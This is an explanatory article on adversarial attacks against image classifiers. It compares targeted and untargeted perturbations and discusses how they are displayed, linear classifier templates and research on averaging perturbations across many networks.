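# Targeted adversarial attacks and the visual patterns they produce, compared with untargeted perturbations

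## What are targeted and untargeted attacks, and how are perturbations displayed?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give it a wrong label, although a person would still see the same thing in it. This change, called the perturbation, is a grid of numbers, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that label, whereas in an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success.

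A perturbation has the same dimensions as an image, so researchers can display it as one. Some perturbations look like television static, while others show outlines or textures of the attack's target class. The difference comes partly from the classifier, partly from how the attack computes the perturbation, and partly from how the paper displays it.

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the well-known attack pictures, has 1,000 classes in its usual form, so a classifier for it produces 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

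The cross-entropy loss for a class c is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to c, or J(x, c) = −log p(c). It is near zero when p(c) is near 1 and grows without limit as p(c) approaches zero. In an example from the lesson notes *Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a standard network, ResNet-50, has a loss of 0.0039 on the label "hog" for a photograph of a pig, which corresponds to a probability of 0.996.

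Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018). To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, written ∇J, which measures how much the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the whole gradient in one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses.

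### The two objectives

Write y for the true label, t for the label that the attacker wants, δ for the perturbation and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest size that δ may have. The two attacks are then:

- Untargeted: make J(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with the size of δ at most ε.
- Targeted: make J(x + δ, t) as small as possible, with the size of δ at most ε.

With only two classes these are the same task, since whatever probability one class loses the other gains. With a thousand classes they come apart, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss makes it clear how. If z(j) is the logit of class j, then

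∇J(x, y) = Σ p(j) · (∇z(j) − ∇z(y)), summed over every class j other than y.

An untargeted step pushes the logit of the true class y down and pushes the other logits up in proportion to their classes' current probabilities, so the most probable wrong classes get most of the push. A targeted step raises the logit of the target class t relative to all the others, even if t was initially improbable. When the classifier is confident of y, the direction of the targeted step is very nearly ∇z(t) − ∇z(y).

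In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They found such mistakes uninteresting, so they targeted the class the network considered least likely, which gives mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, chose targets in other ways, reporting results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. They set untargeted attacks aside as strictly less powerful, because an attacker could run a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image.

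Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, distinguishes three forms of attack, only one of which has a fixed budget: find the smallest change that achieves the label, find the best loss within a budget, or minimise a weighted sum of size and loss. With suitable constants, Chan notes, all three reach the same optimum. In practice, they can change an image differently. A smallest-change attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's top two classes tie, whereas an attack with a budget need not stop there and usually uses most of its budget.

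### Budgets, norms and steps

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 2 lets every pixel value change by up to 2. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attack changes each value by 2 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is 2 and the L2 norm is about 776. An L2 budget of 776 would also let the attack change nine values by the full 255 and leave the rest alone. An L2 budget therefore allows strong local marks, whereas an L-infinity budget forces the attack to spread its changes out.

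Perturbation budgets from different papers can be compared only after converting them to the same pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, while Kurakin and colleagues use one from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 in Kurakin's paper is about 0.063 on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

The simplest way to spend an L-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change. If no change may exceed ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps:

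- Untargeted: δ = +ε · sign(∇J(x, y))
- Targeted: δ = −ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

Using only the sign of the gradient changes a pixel with a negligible gradient exactly as strongly as the pixel that matters most, so the picture shows the pattern of pluses and minuses but loses any shape that lay in the gradient's magnitude. The corresponding step for an L2 budget divides the gradient by its own length, which keeps the proportions between pixels. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

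A single-step attack relies on the gradient at the original image, which is often a poor guide to the rest of the neighbourhood. The iterated version takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, scaling or clipping the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. This last operation is called projection, and the method that includes it is called projected gradient descent. Under L-infinity, projection cuts each oversized change down to ε, which flattens the peaks of the pattern. Under L2, it scales the whole perturbation down by one factor, which preserves its shape.

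Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step, using 20 steps for a budget of 16. They found that iteration produces much finer perturbations, while a single large step adds noise of size ε across the whole image and eventually makes it unrecognisable to people too. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports ImageNet error rates of 63% to 69% for the one-step untargeted method with budgets between 2 and 32 levels, compared with more than 99% for the iterated attack towards the least likely class. These rates include every misclassification, so the second is not a targeted success rate, which would include only images given the chosen label.

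The pig image is an example of an iterated untargeted attack. With a budget of 2 levels, the loss on "hog" rose from 0.0039 to only 0.08 after 15 steps, but reached 11.9 after 20. By the end, the model gave "wombat" a probability of 99.99%. The attack starts slowly because each term in the gradient formula above is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class, and those probabilities add up to only 0.004 at first. The code in *Introduction to adversarial robustness* steps along the raw gradient, so its first steps are tiny, whereas sign steps would have been full size from the start.

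The one-step method has remained in use longer than the networks it was first tried on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on attacking and protecting image datasets, still gives the 2014 formula.

### The ostrich and the panda

The first famous pictures of adversarial examples came from a targeted attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen. Finding this perturbation exactly is generally too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on the chosen label, and searched over the weighting.

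They attacked AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time. It classified all the perturbed photographs as "ostrich, Struthio camelus", although the photographs were varied and, according to the paper, picked strictly at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is about 1.7 levels out of 255.

The panda example from Goodfellow and colleagues is the untargeted counterpart. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The formula contains only the panda label, so nobody chose gibbon as the target, and it happened to be the class that gained most from the step. The figure also shows that GoogLeNet labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence,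 so even the network used to compute the pattern did not classify it as a gibbon.

Most people who have seen a picture of an adversarial perturbation have seen this one. It combines an untargeted objective with the sign operation, which together should produce a multicoloured mosaic. The picture is therefore weak evidence about what a targeted attack under another norm would produce.

### From numbers to a picture

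A perturbation can't be displayed directly because some of its values are negative and the changes are too small to see. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied each change by 10, added 128, and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 255, a method later papers have copied. Mid-grey then means no change, lighter means the attack brightened the pixel, and darker means the attack dimmed it. For example, a change of +6 is displayed as 60 + 128 = 188, while a change of −13 gives −130 + 128 = −2, which is clipped to 0.

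Changes of more than about 12 levels in either direction reach the end of the scale, so −13 and −40 both look black. For colour images, the rule applies to red, green and blue separately, so a patch that gained only red looks reddish on grey.

If the magnification factor is fixed, a reader can at least calculate the perturbation's original size from the image. Magnified ten times, the ostrich perturbations, which average 1.7 levels, would typically appear about 17 levels above or below grey, which is still faint.

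Many images of perturbations are not scaled by a fixed factor. In *Adversarial Examples*, a University of Toronto notebook for students, a targeted attack turns a handwritten 5 into a 3, and the code then plots the noise with no stated scale. The plotting command maps the smallest value to one end of the colour range and the largest to the other, so a perturbation with a peak of 2 levels would look identical to the same pattern with a peak of 16. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, the first would occupy a narrow band of greys from 108 to 148, and the second would exceed the range at both ends.

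The panda figure is an extreme case. Its middle panel shows the sign pattern, with every value at +1 or −1 and ".007 ×" printed beside it. The pattern is therefore drawn about 143 times stronger than the change to the image, and it would look the same for any ε. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the network's 32-bit input and was too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication, so the two printed pandas should be identical pixel by pixel.

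Then there is the question of what the plus and minus signs refer to. In the targeted formula above, the minus sign is part of the attack, because it sends the image down the loss. Some papers have a second minus sign that is pure bookkeeping. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, build up their perturbation along the gradient of the loss on the target label and then subtract it from the image, as they had already done in *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019). If one draws the stored perturbation directly, the drawing is a photographic negative of what happened to the image:

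| Change to the pixel value | Shown if the paper adds its perturbation | Shown if the paper subtracts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 |
| +6 | 188 | 68 |
| −6 | 68 | 188 |
| −13 | 0 | 255 |

The notation does not reliably show whether a perturbation is added or subtracted. The 2021 paper's problem statement adds the perturbation to the image, and the subtraction appears only in the algorithm. A variant in the same paper, meant for explaining classifiers, tests at each round whether the reversed perturbation works at least as well and, if so, continues with the reversed one.

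Suppose that an attack makes a model classify a photograph of a dog as a "school bus", and the drawing of the perturbation shows a faint dog. If the dog's light parts are dark in the drawing and its dark parts are light, the perturbation is cancelling the dog. If the light parts are light and the dark parts are dark, it is reinforcing the dog, which would be much harder to explain. These interpretations swap if the drawing shows the perturbation with its sign reversed. A second figure from Szegedy and colleagues, of cars that a car detector no longer recognises, shows only the absolute value of each change, so readers can't tell whether the perturbation cancels or reinforces the image.

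## Why would a perturbation resemble a class at all?

A linear classifier is simple enough that one can work out an attack on it by hand. To score a class, it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The score, or logit, of class k is z(k) = w_k · x + b_k, where x is the list of pixel values, w_k is the list of weights for that class and b_k is the constant. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on image recognition, use ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers per image, so the weights form a table with 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

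Each row of a linear classifier's weight matrix has as many numbers as an image, so one can draw it as an image, called the class's template. The course notes *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) describe scoring as template matching and use ships as an example. Ship photographs contain a lot of water, so one would expect the "ship" weights to be positive for blue and negative for red and green.

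If an attacker raises one pixel by one unit, the logit z(k) rises by that pixel's weight in w_k, so the input gradient of z(k) is w_k. Under an L2 budget, the perturbation that raises the "ship" logit most is a scaled copy of the ship template, so it looks like a ship if the template does.

Whether the template looks like a ship depends on training. For each training image x, gradient descent adds a small multiple of x to w_k. The multiple is positive if x belongs to class k and negative if it doesn't, and it is larger in magnitude when the classifier's probability for k is further from the correct answer. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the result as the initial template plus a succession of rescaled training images. Colours and layouts that most ship photographs share accumulate in this sum, while details that vary between photographs blur together. The sum also includes the random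 values training started from.

### The two attack directions

For a linear classifier, each ∇z(k) in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is simply the template w_k. The gradient of the loss on a class c then becomes Σ p(k) w_k − w_c, which is the average of all the templates, weighted by the classifier's current probabilities, minus the template of c. An untargeted attack follows this gradient upwards for the true class y and a targeted attack follows it downwards for the target t, so their directions are:

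- Untargeted: Σ p(k) w_k − w_y
- Targeted: w_t − Σ p(k) w_k

Suppose there are three classes, and the classifier gives the true class y a probability of 0.90, a rival a 0.08 and the target t 0.02. Each attack then mixes the three templates in these amounts:

| Template | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| True class, w_y | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Rival, w_a | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Target, w_t | +0.02 | +0.98 |

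Both attacks subtract the template of the true class, which causes the masking effect, where a perturbation looks like a faint negative of the original object. They also add templates of other classes, which causes the generation effect, where another class's features appear. The targeted attack adds almost nothing but the target's template, while the untargeted attack adds mostly the rival's, and the target's makes up only a fifth of what it adds.

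The untargeted numbers are smaller overall, but this rarely matters because attackers usually rescale the perturbation to fill the budget. The proportions within each column determine what the perturbation looks like.

With a thousand classes, the untargeted mixture can become unreadable. If the remaining probability of 0.10 were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, each of their templates would have a weight of about 0.0001, and the added part would be an average of all 999. If one wrong class has most of that probability, it is likely to be similar to the true class, such as another breed of sled dog. The numbers in each column of the table add up to zero, so anything common to all the templates cancels out. Subtracting one sled dog template from another removes most of the dog and leaves the small differences between breeds, which the attack then scales up to use the full perturbation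 budget.

During a multi-step attack on a linear classifier, the templates stay fixed but the probabilities change. Suppose untargeted steps have brought the three probabilities to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The next step is −0.70 w_y + 0.65 w_a + 0.05 w_t, so the rival's template now makes up 93% of the added part, up from 80%. An untargeted attack that runs long enough comes to resemble a targeted attack toward whichever class became most probable.

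A targeted attack with cross-entropy weakens instead, because every number in its column shrinks towards zero as the target's probability approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) shows this on ResNet-50, where the gap between the target's logit and the others grew for a few steps and then stalled. One remedy the paper discusses is to maximise the target's logit directly, which for a linear classifier means adding w_t and subtracting nothing. On ResNet-50 this kept the gap growing but also raised the logits of other classes, as one would expect if the features that classes share no longer cancel.

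Untargeted attacks give little weight to improbable classes, which also matters to people who use attacks to explain classifiers. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) combines untargeted attacks with targeted ones because the untargeted gradient carries little information about those classes.

With only two classes, the untargeted and targeted directions are both multiples of w_t − w_y. The untargeted attack multiplies this difference by p(t) and the targeted attack by p(y), so the two perturbations are identical once scaled to the same budget.

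### A goldfish template on ImageNet

Andrej Karpathy tried this on real photographs in a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier directly on the pixel values. With 12,288 values per image and 1,000 classes, the classifier had 12.3 million weights. Its best version labelled only 3.0% of images correctly, though guessing would give 0.1%.

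Karpathy got the classifier to label a photograph "goldfish" by adding a fraction of the goldfish template to the image. He didn't need backpropagation, because the template is the gradient. The same method worked on random noise.

The post also includes an example small enough to check by hand, with ten input values, ten weights and two classes:

| Position | Input x | Weight w | Perturbed input x + 0.5w |
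|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −4 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The original input has a score of −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability for class 1. Each of the ten values then moves by 0.5 in the direction of its weight, which adds 0.5 to the score. Together, these changes raise the score by 5, to 2, and the probability to 88%.

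Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that an image has thousands of values. If n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, a sign perturbation with budget ε changes the score by ε · m · n. This change grows with n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unperturbed image also grows with n. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and their templates looked alike. Making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images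 and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels alone did not make the perturbation harder to see.

### Threes and sevens

The best-known linear counterexample to the idea that perturbations resemble classes also comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. A sign perturbation with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet in the caption they describe the perturbation as "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

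The sign operation is a better explanation for the noise than the lack of a chosen target, which can't be the reason because targeted and untargeted attacks coincide when there are only two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point to a noisy border, three to five pixels wide, around the pattern. The digits hardly ever reach this border, so its weights are close to zero but not exactly zero. Taking the sign turns each of these weights into a full-strength positive or negative perturbation.

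Suppose, for example, that the weights in a four-pixel-wide border of an MNIST image are on average a hundredth of the size of the weights inside. The border covers 384 of the 784 pixels, so it fills 49% of the sign pattern at full contrast, but it contributes only about 1% of the change in the score. In a drawing of the raw gradient, the border would be almost uniformly grey.

Galloway and colleagues tested the two versions on their own 3-versus-7 classifier. The sign perturbation gave an error rate of 59.1%. The raw gradient, scaled up a hundredfold from unit length and clipped at the same budget of 0.25, gave an error rate of 58.9% with less distortion (4.00% instead of 4.57%). In their pictures of digits perturbed along the raw gradient, an average 3 is clearly visible on top of the 7s and an average 7 on top of the 3s. The parts of the sign pattern that make it hard to read therefore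 contributed very little to the classifier's errors.

The sign operation only partly explains why the perturbation is hard to read, because the raw weights printed in the original paper are not easy to read either. Tanay and Griffin think these weights resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. The later paper, which Tanay co-wrote, compares the faint dark pixels in the same image to a slightly rotated question mark, and finds a visible 3 and 7 only in the weights of its own classifier. That classifier started from the difference between the two average digits and was trained with a penalty on large weights.

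### Regularisation and noisy templates

This penalty is a form of regularisation called weight decay. It shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the training images keep pushing it away from zero. This removes much of the random starting noise. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image has the value 0, so the images never change its weight. The weight would otherwise keep its random initial value, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero. A sign picture would still show it at full strength, because even a tiny weight has a sign.

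Karpathy needed a weight decay of 100, far above the 0.0005 usual for deep networks, before the ImageNet templates stopped looking like blobs of noise. The model with the smoothest templates classified only 1.6% of images correctly, while the best model had noisier templates and reached 3.0%. Fooling the model with the smoothest templates took visible changes to the photograph. A model with very little regularisation reached 2.8%, but it assigned the wrong class with 100% confidence to altered images that were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

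Szegedy and colleagues had measured the same trade-off on MNIST with all ten digits. As they raised the weight decay of a linear classifier from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1, its test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%. The average distortion needed to reduce its accuracy to zero also rose, from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To make a classifier harder to fool, regularisation has to change the direction of the template as well as shrink the weights. Karpathy's intuition was that with smaller weights, an attacker has to change the image more to move the score by a given amount. But as Galloway and colleagues point out, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the decision boundary where it was. Smaller weights then make the classifier less confident, but the attacker needs exactly the same perturbation to change the label.

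Tanay and Griffin measured this change of direction. They trained support vector machines on 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation and computed the angle between each template and the difference of the two average digits. At the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the template looked like that difference. As they weakened the regularisation, the template first picked up other smooth patterns, and the test error fell. With regularisation weaker than the best setting, the machine overfitted, learning quirks of its training images that do not recur in new ones. The template came to look like random noise, and the angle reached about 83 degrees.

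Tanay and Griffin produced the same change in an artificial problem where the right template is known. Every image had noise in its left half, while its right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned weights near zero on the left and uniform weights on the right, so the attack turned black into white. The perturbed images were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they really did belong to the other class. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. The template barely changed with regularisation, but without it the classifier memorised the noise images, and its perturbation became fine-grained, barely perceptible and visually meaningless, even though the classifier was still linear.

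Noise of this kind can get into a template without reducing accuracy. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) shows this by adding to the template a multiple of a pattern u that natural images do not contain, so that u · x = 0 for every natural image x. The extra term is zero for these images, so their scores do not change. However, an attacker who adds a little of u to an image can now change its score a lot. In the 3-versus-7 version of the experiment, the altered classifiers performed the same on ordinary digits but became more vulnerable as the researchers added more of u. Therefore, neither a classifier's accuracy nor its predictions on natural images determine what its templates look like.

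*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) separates the two parts of a template exactly. It assumes that a true weight vector determines each input's class and that the classifier has learned an imperfect version of that vector. The learned weights then split into a part along the true vector and a remainder at right angles to it. A perturbation at right angles to the true vector does not change the true class. With an L2 budget of ε, it can flip the predicted label only if ε times the length of the remainder is at least the absolute value of the input's score.

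If the remainder is zero, an attack can succeed only by changing the evidence for the true class, as in the black-and-white problem. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for normally distributed random inputs and a fixed budget, the chance that a class-preserving attack exists approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, unless the classifier has learned the true direction perfectly. The enlarged digits behaved differently because enlarging a digit also increases its score, which doesn't happen with random inputs.

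### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The final layer of a deep network is a linear classifier. The earlier layers convert the image into a list of features, and the final layer applies a set of weights for each class to those features. Weng and colleagues derived the gradient of the targeted loss at this layer and obtained the same formula as above, so in the three-class example the final-layer weights would again be multiplied by −0.90, −0.08 and +0.98.

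By the chain rule, a deep network's pixel template for a class is the class's final-layer weights multiplied by a table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. This table depends on the image, so the network has a different goldfish template for every photograph, unlike a linear classifier, which has only one. The template also changes as the attack alters the photograph.

The linear picture can still be a good approximation in a small neighbourhood of an image. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is exactly a linear classifier with fixed templates as long as the perturbation does not switch any unit on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of a similar network, trained on MNIST, as they moved an image along its sign perturbation. The curves consisted of conspicuously straight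 pieces.

They also suspected that deep networks learn roughly the same templates as a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they gave adversarial examples made for the deep network to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a third model, which scores images by their distance from stored points, the equivalent figure was 54.3%. MNIST suits this comparison, though, because its digits are centred and similar in size, so a single template per class can classify many of them correctly, whereas a goldfish can be anywhere in a photograph and face either way.

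There are also reasons to expect that a deep network's template for the target will not look like the target. *Deep Neural Networks* derives the best templates for a given training image when training includes regularisation. The best template for the correct class is proportional to the image itself, and the best template for every wrong class is proportional to the image's negative. A targeted attack along such a template would therefore produce a negative of the source object, whatever the target was. Without regularisation, the wrong-class templates keep some of their random initial values, and they keep more as the number of classes grows, because training then changes each template less.

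Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that the noise-like perturbations of deep networks come from overfitting, as they do in a badly regularised linear classifier. However, different models agree on the same wrong digit, which counts against this hypothesis because models that had each memorised their own noise would be unlikely to agree.

Even if they are right, ordinary weight decay may not solve the problem. In one experiment, they rescaled the digit images before training so that every direction of variation had equal weight. The regularised linear classifier then had a test error of only 1.5%, but a few pixels in the top right corner dominated its template, and a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. Weight decay had limited the weights on the rescaled data but not on the original pixels. A deep network also applies most of its weights to features rather than to pixels.

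What researchers usually see when they raise the score of a target class on an ordinary deep network is a grainy version of the original image, whereas the same procedure on an adversarially trained classifier, one trained on attacked images, produces pictures that resemble the target, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

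## How do the two kinds of attack differ on a single image?

A perturbation computed for one photograph on one ordinary deep network usually looks like noise, whether or not the attack has a target. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* says that such perturbations typically look like "random or mildly-textured noise" to a human, and concludes that people can learn little about a network from them. The loss gradients that attacks follow look much the same. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows gradients from standard networks, and a person can't make out any pattern in them.

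If deep networks behave like linear classifiers, the noise from either kind of attack should contain a trace of the source class being subtracted, and in a targeted attack it should also contain a trace of the target class being added.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for where targeted perturbations promote the target class and where they suppress the true class, without relying on what people can see. They divided attacked ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the true class's logit recovered and how far the target's logit fell. They counted a square as mainly promoting the target if the target's logit fell by more than twice as much as the true class's recovered, and as mainly suppressing the true class if the true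 class's logit recovered by more than twice as much as the target's fell.

In one example, the attack made a network label a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog". The squares over the dog's face mostly suppressed the "Japanese spaniel" label, while squares in the area the network now relied on for "bullfrog" mostly promoted that label. When Xu and colleagues attacked the same photograph with "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer" as the target, different squares promoted the target.

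When an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" could change only the area that mattered most for "flatworm", its strongest local distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Reaching the chosen target by attacking only the source object therefore required much stronger local distortion.

Inside the network, too, when an attack changed the label for a table lamp to "studio couch", late-layer units that respond to lamps became less active and units that respond to sofas became more active. A targeted perturbation can therefore suppress the original class and promote the target class while a person sees only noise. But a perturbation can lower the spaniel logit without looking like a negative of a spaniel, so these measurements don't show that the masking or generation effect is present in the pixels.

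### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) argued in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations contain recognisable features, but that people miss them for two reasons. Network gradients are noisy, and an attack can fool a network without altering the whole object, so each perturbation may contain only fragments of it. If the noise and fragments differ between networks, averaging many perturbations of the same photograph should cancel the noise and join up the fragments.

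They took 270 ImageNet networks from a public collection and 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, including great white shark, ambulance, teapot and pizza. For each photograph, they made ten copies per network, added different random noise to each copy and computed a perturbation for it. They then averaged the photograph's 2,700 perturbations into one. Four other networks served as test models.

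The added noise had a standard deviation of about 5 or 13 levels out of 255, depending on the attack. Because noise alone can change a network's output, the researchers corrected the logits for each noisy copy so that every attack started from the logits of the clean photograph.

They used three untargeted attacks. The first was the basic iterative method, the iterated sign attack described earlier, with a budget of about 5 levels. The second was Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, and the third was DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

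The averages showed a faint negative of the source object, which is the masking effect. Menn and colleagues reversed the sign, so the published pictures show the shark or the frog as a positive image. They also adjusted the mean and variance to match those of ordinary photographs.

Attacks normally clip the attacked image to the valid range of pixel values, but Menn and colleagues skipped this step, which makes these pictures more trustworthy. With clipping, a fully white pixel can only become darker, so the white parts of a photograph would tend to be dark in the perturbation and light again once the sign was reversed. Clipping alone could therefore have made the object appear in the average.

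Twelve people then tried to match the averaged perturbations from the basic iterative method to the 20 class names. The researchers split the pictures into four groups and discarded the highest and lowest score for each group. The remaining answers were right 80.7% of the time. Having a list of names made the task easier than naming an unknown shape, but guessing from the list would be right only 5% of the time.

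Menn and colleagues also tested whether VGG-16, one of the test networks, could recognise the source class from the perturbation alone. They used only its scores for the 20 classes and halved the contrast of the perturbations, which improved its accuracy. To compare attack strength, they replaced each value in a perturbation with its sign, scaled the result to a budget of 0.02 and added it to the photograph, so that single and averaged perturbations had the same size. All the single perturbations came from ResNet-50.

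| Measurement | Basic iterative method | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 recognises the source class, single perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 recognises the source class, averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Accuracy of the three other test networks, single perturbation | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy of the three other test networks, averaged perturbation | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
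| Accuracy of ResNet-50, single perturbation | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50, averaged perturbation | 13.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

The four test networks had an average accuracy of 81.8% on clean photographs, and random noise of the same size as the perturbations barely changed this. VGG-16 recognised nothing in a perturbation made from ResNet-50 alone, which reduced the accuracy of other networks only moderately. The averaged perturbation was recognisable, and it reduced the accuracy of networks not used to make it much more than the ResNet-50 perturbation did.

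### Where the averaged perturbation does its damage

In a longer 2023 follow-up, the same group used pixel-level outlines of the objects to split each perturbation into an object part and a background part. They ran this test with and without the added noise. Without it, the object part alone reduced accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.9% and 39.2%, depending on the attack. The background part alone reduced it only to between 65.0% and 69.8%, even though the background covered more of the picture.

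Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.1 cut accuracy to as low as 11.3% under the object part, but never below about 61% under the background part.

This is good evidence of where the damage occurs, but weaker evidence that the recognisable shape causes it. A classifier that works properly relies mostly on the object, so any effective perturbation should do more harm there, whether or not it forms a recognisable shape.

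The follow-up also measured the cosine similarity between perturbations from different attack algorithms, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Within the outline of the object, the average similarity for single-network perturbations was between 0.13 and 0.31. Averaging over networks raised this to between 0.40 and 0.58, and adding the noisy copies raised it slightly more, to between 0.43 and 0.64. Because the attacks have quite different objectives, the similarity must come from something about the photograph or the networks.

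That pattern doesn't depend on gradients. The group also tried the Square attack, which tests random square-shaped changes, and the one-pixel attack, here with three pixels per attempt. Both search by trial and error. Their averages again showed a negative of the source object, although the attacks needed so much computation that the group tested only 40 photographs with the Square attack and ten with the one-pixel attack.

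### Why the target is harder to see

Untargeted attacks generated from each of 270 networks on the same photograph all have to remove evidence for the same class, but they can differ in what they add.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured this kind of disagreement on five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They computed one-step untargeted perturbations on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified a perturbed image, they gave it the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time, depending on the pair. Averaging over such networks would preserve the subtraction they have in common and blur the additions, which explains why untargeted averages show mostly masking.

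Untargeted attacks can also produce the generation effect. On MNIST, the follow-up averaged perturbations from 100 networks with the same architecture. For an image of a 1, one untargeted average contained a blurred 4, and another attack produced a clear 7. With only ten classes and nearly identical networks, the perturbations are more likely to push the image toward the same class.

Choosing a target determines which class to add, but networks can still add it in different ways. In an example from Menn and colleagues, two networks might add different features to change a car into a plane.

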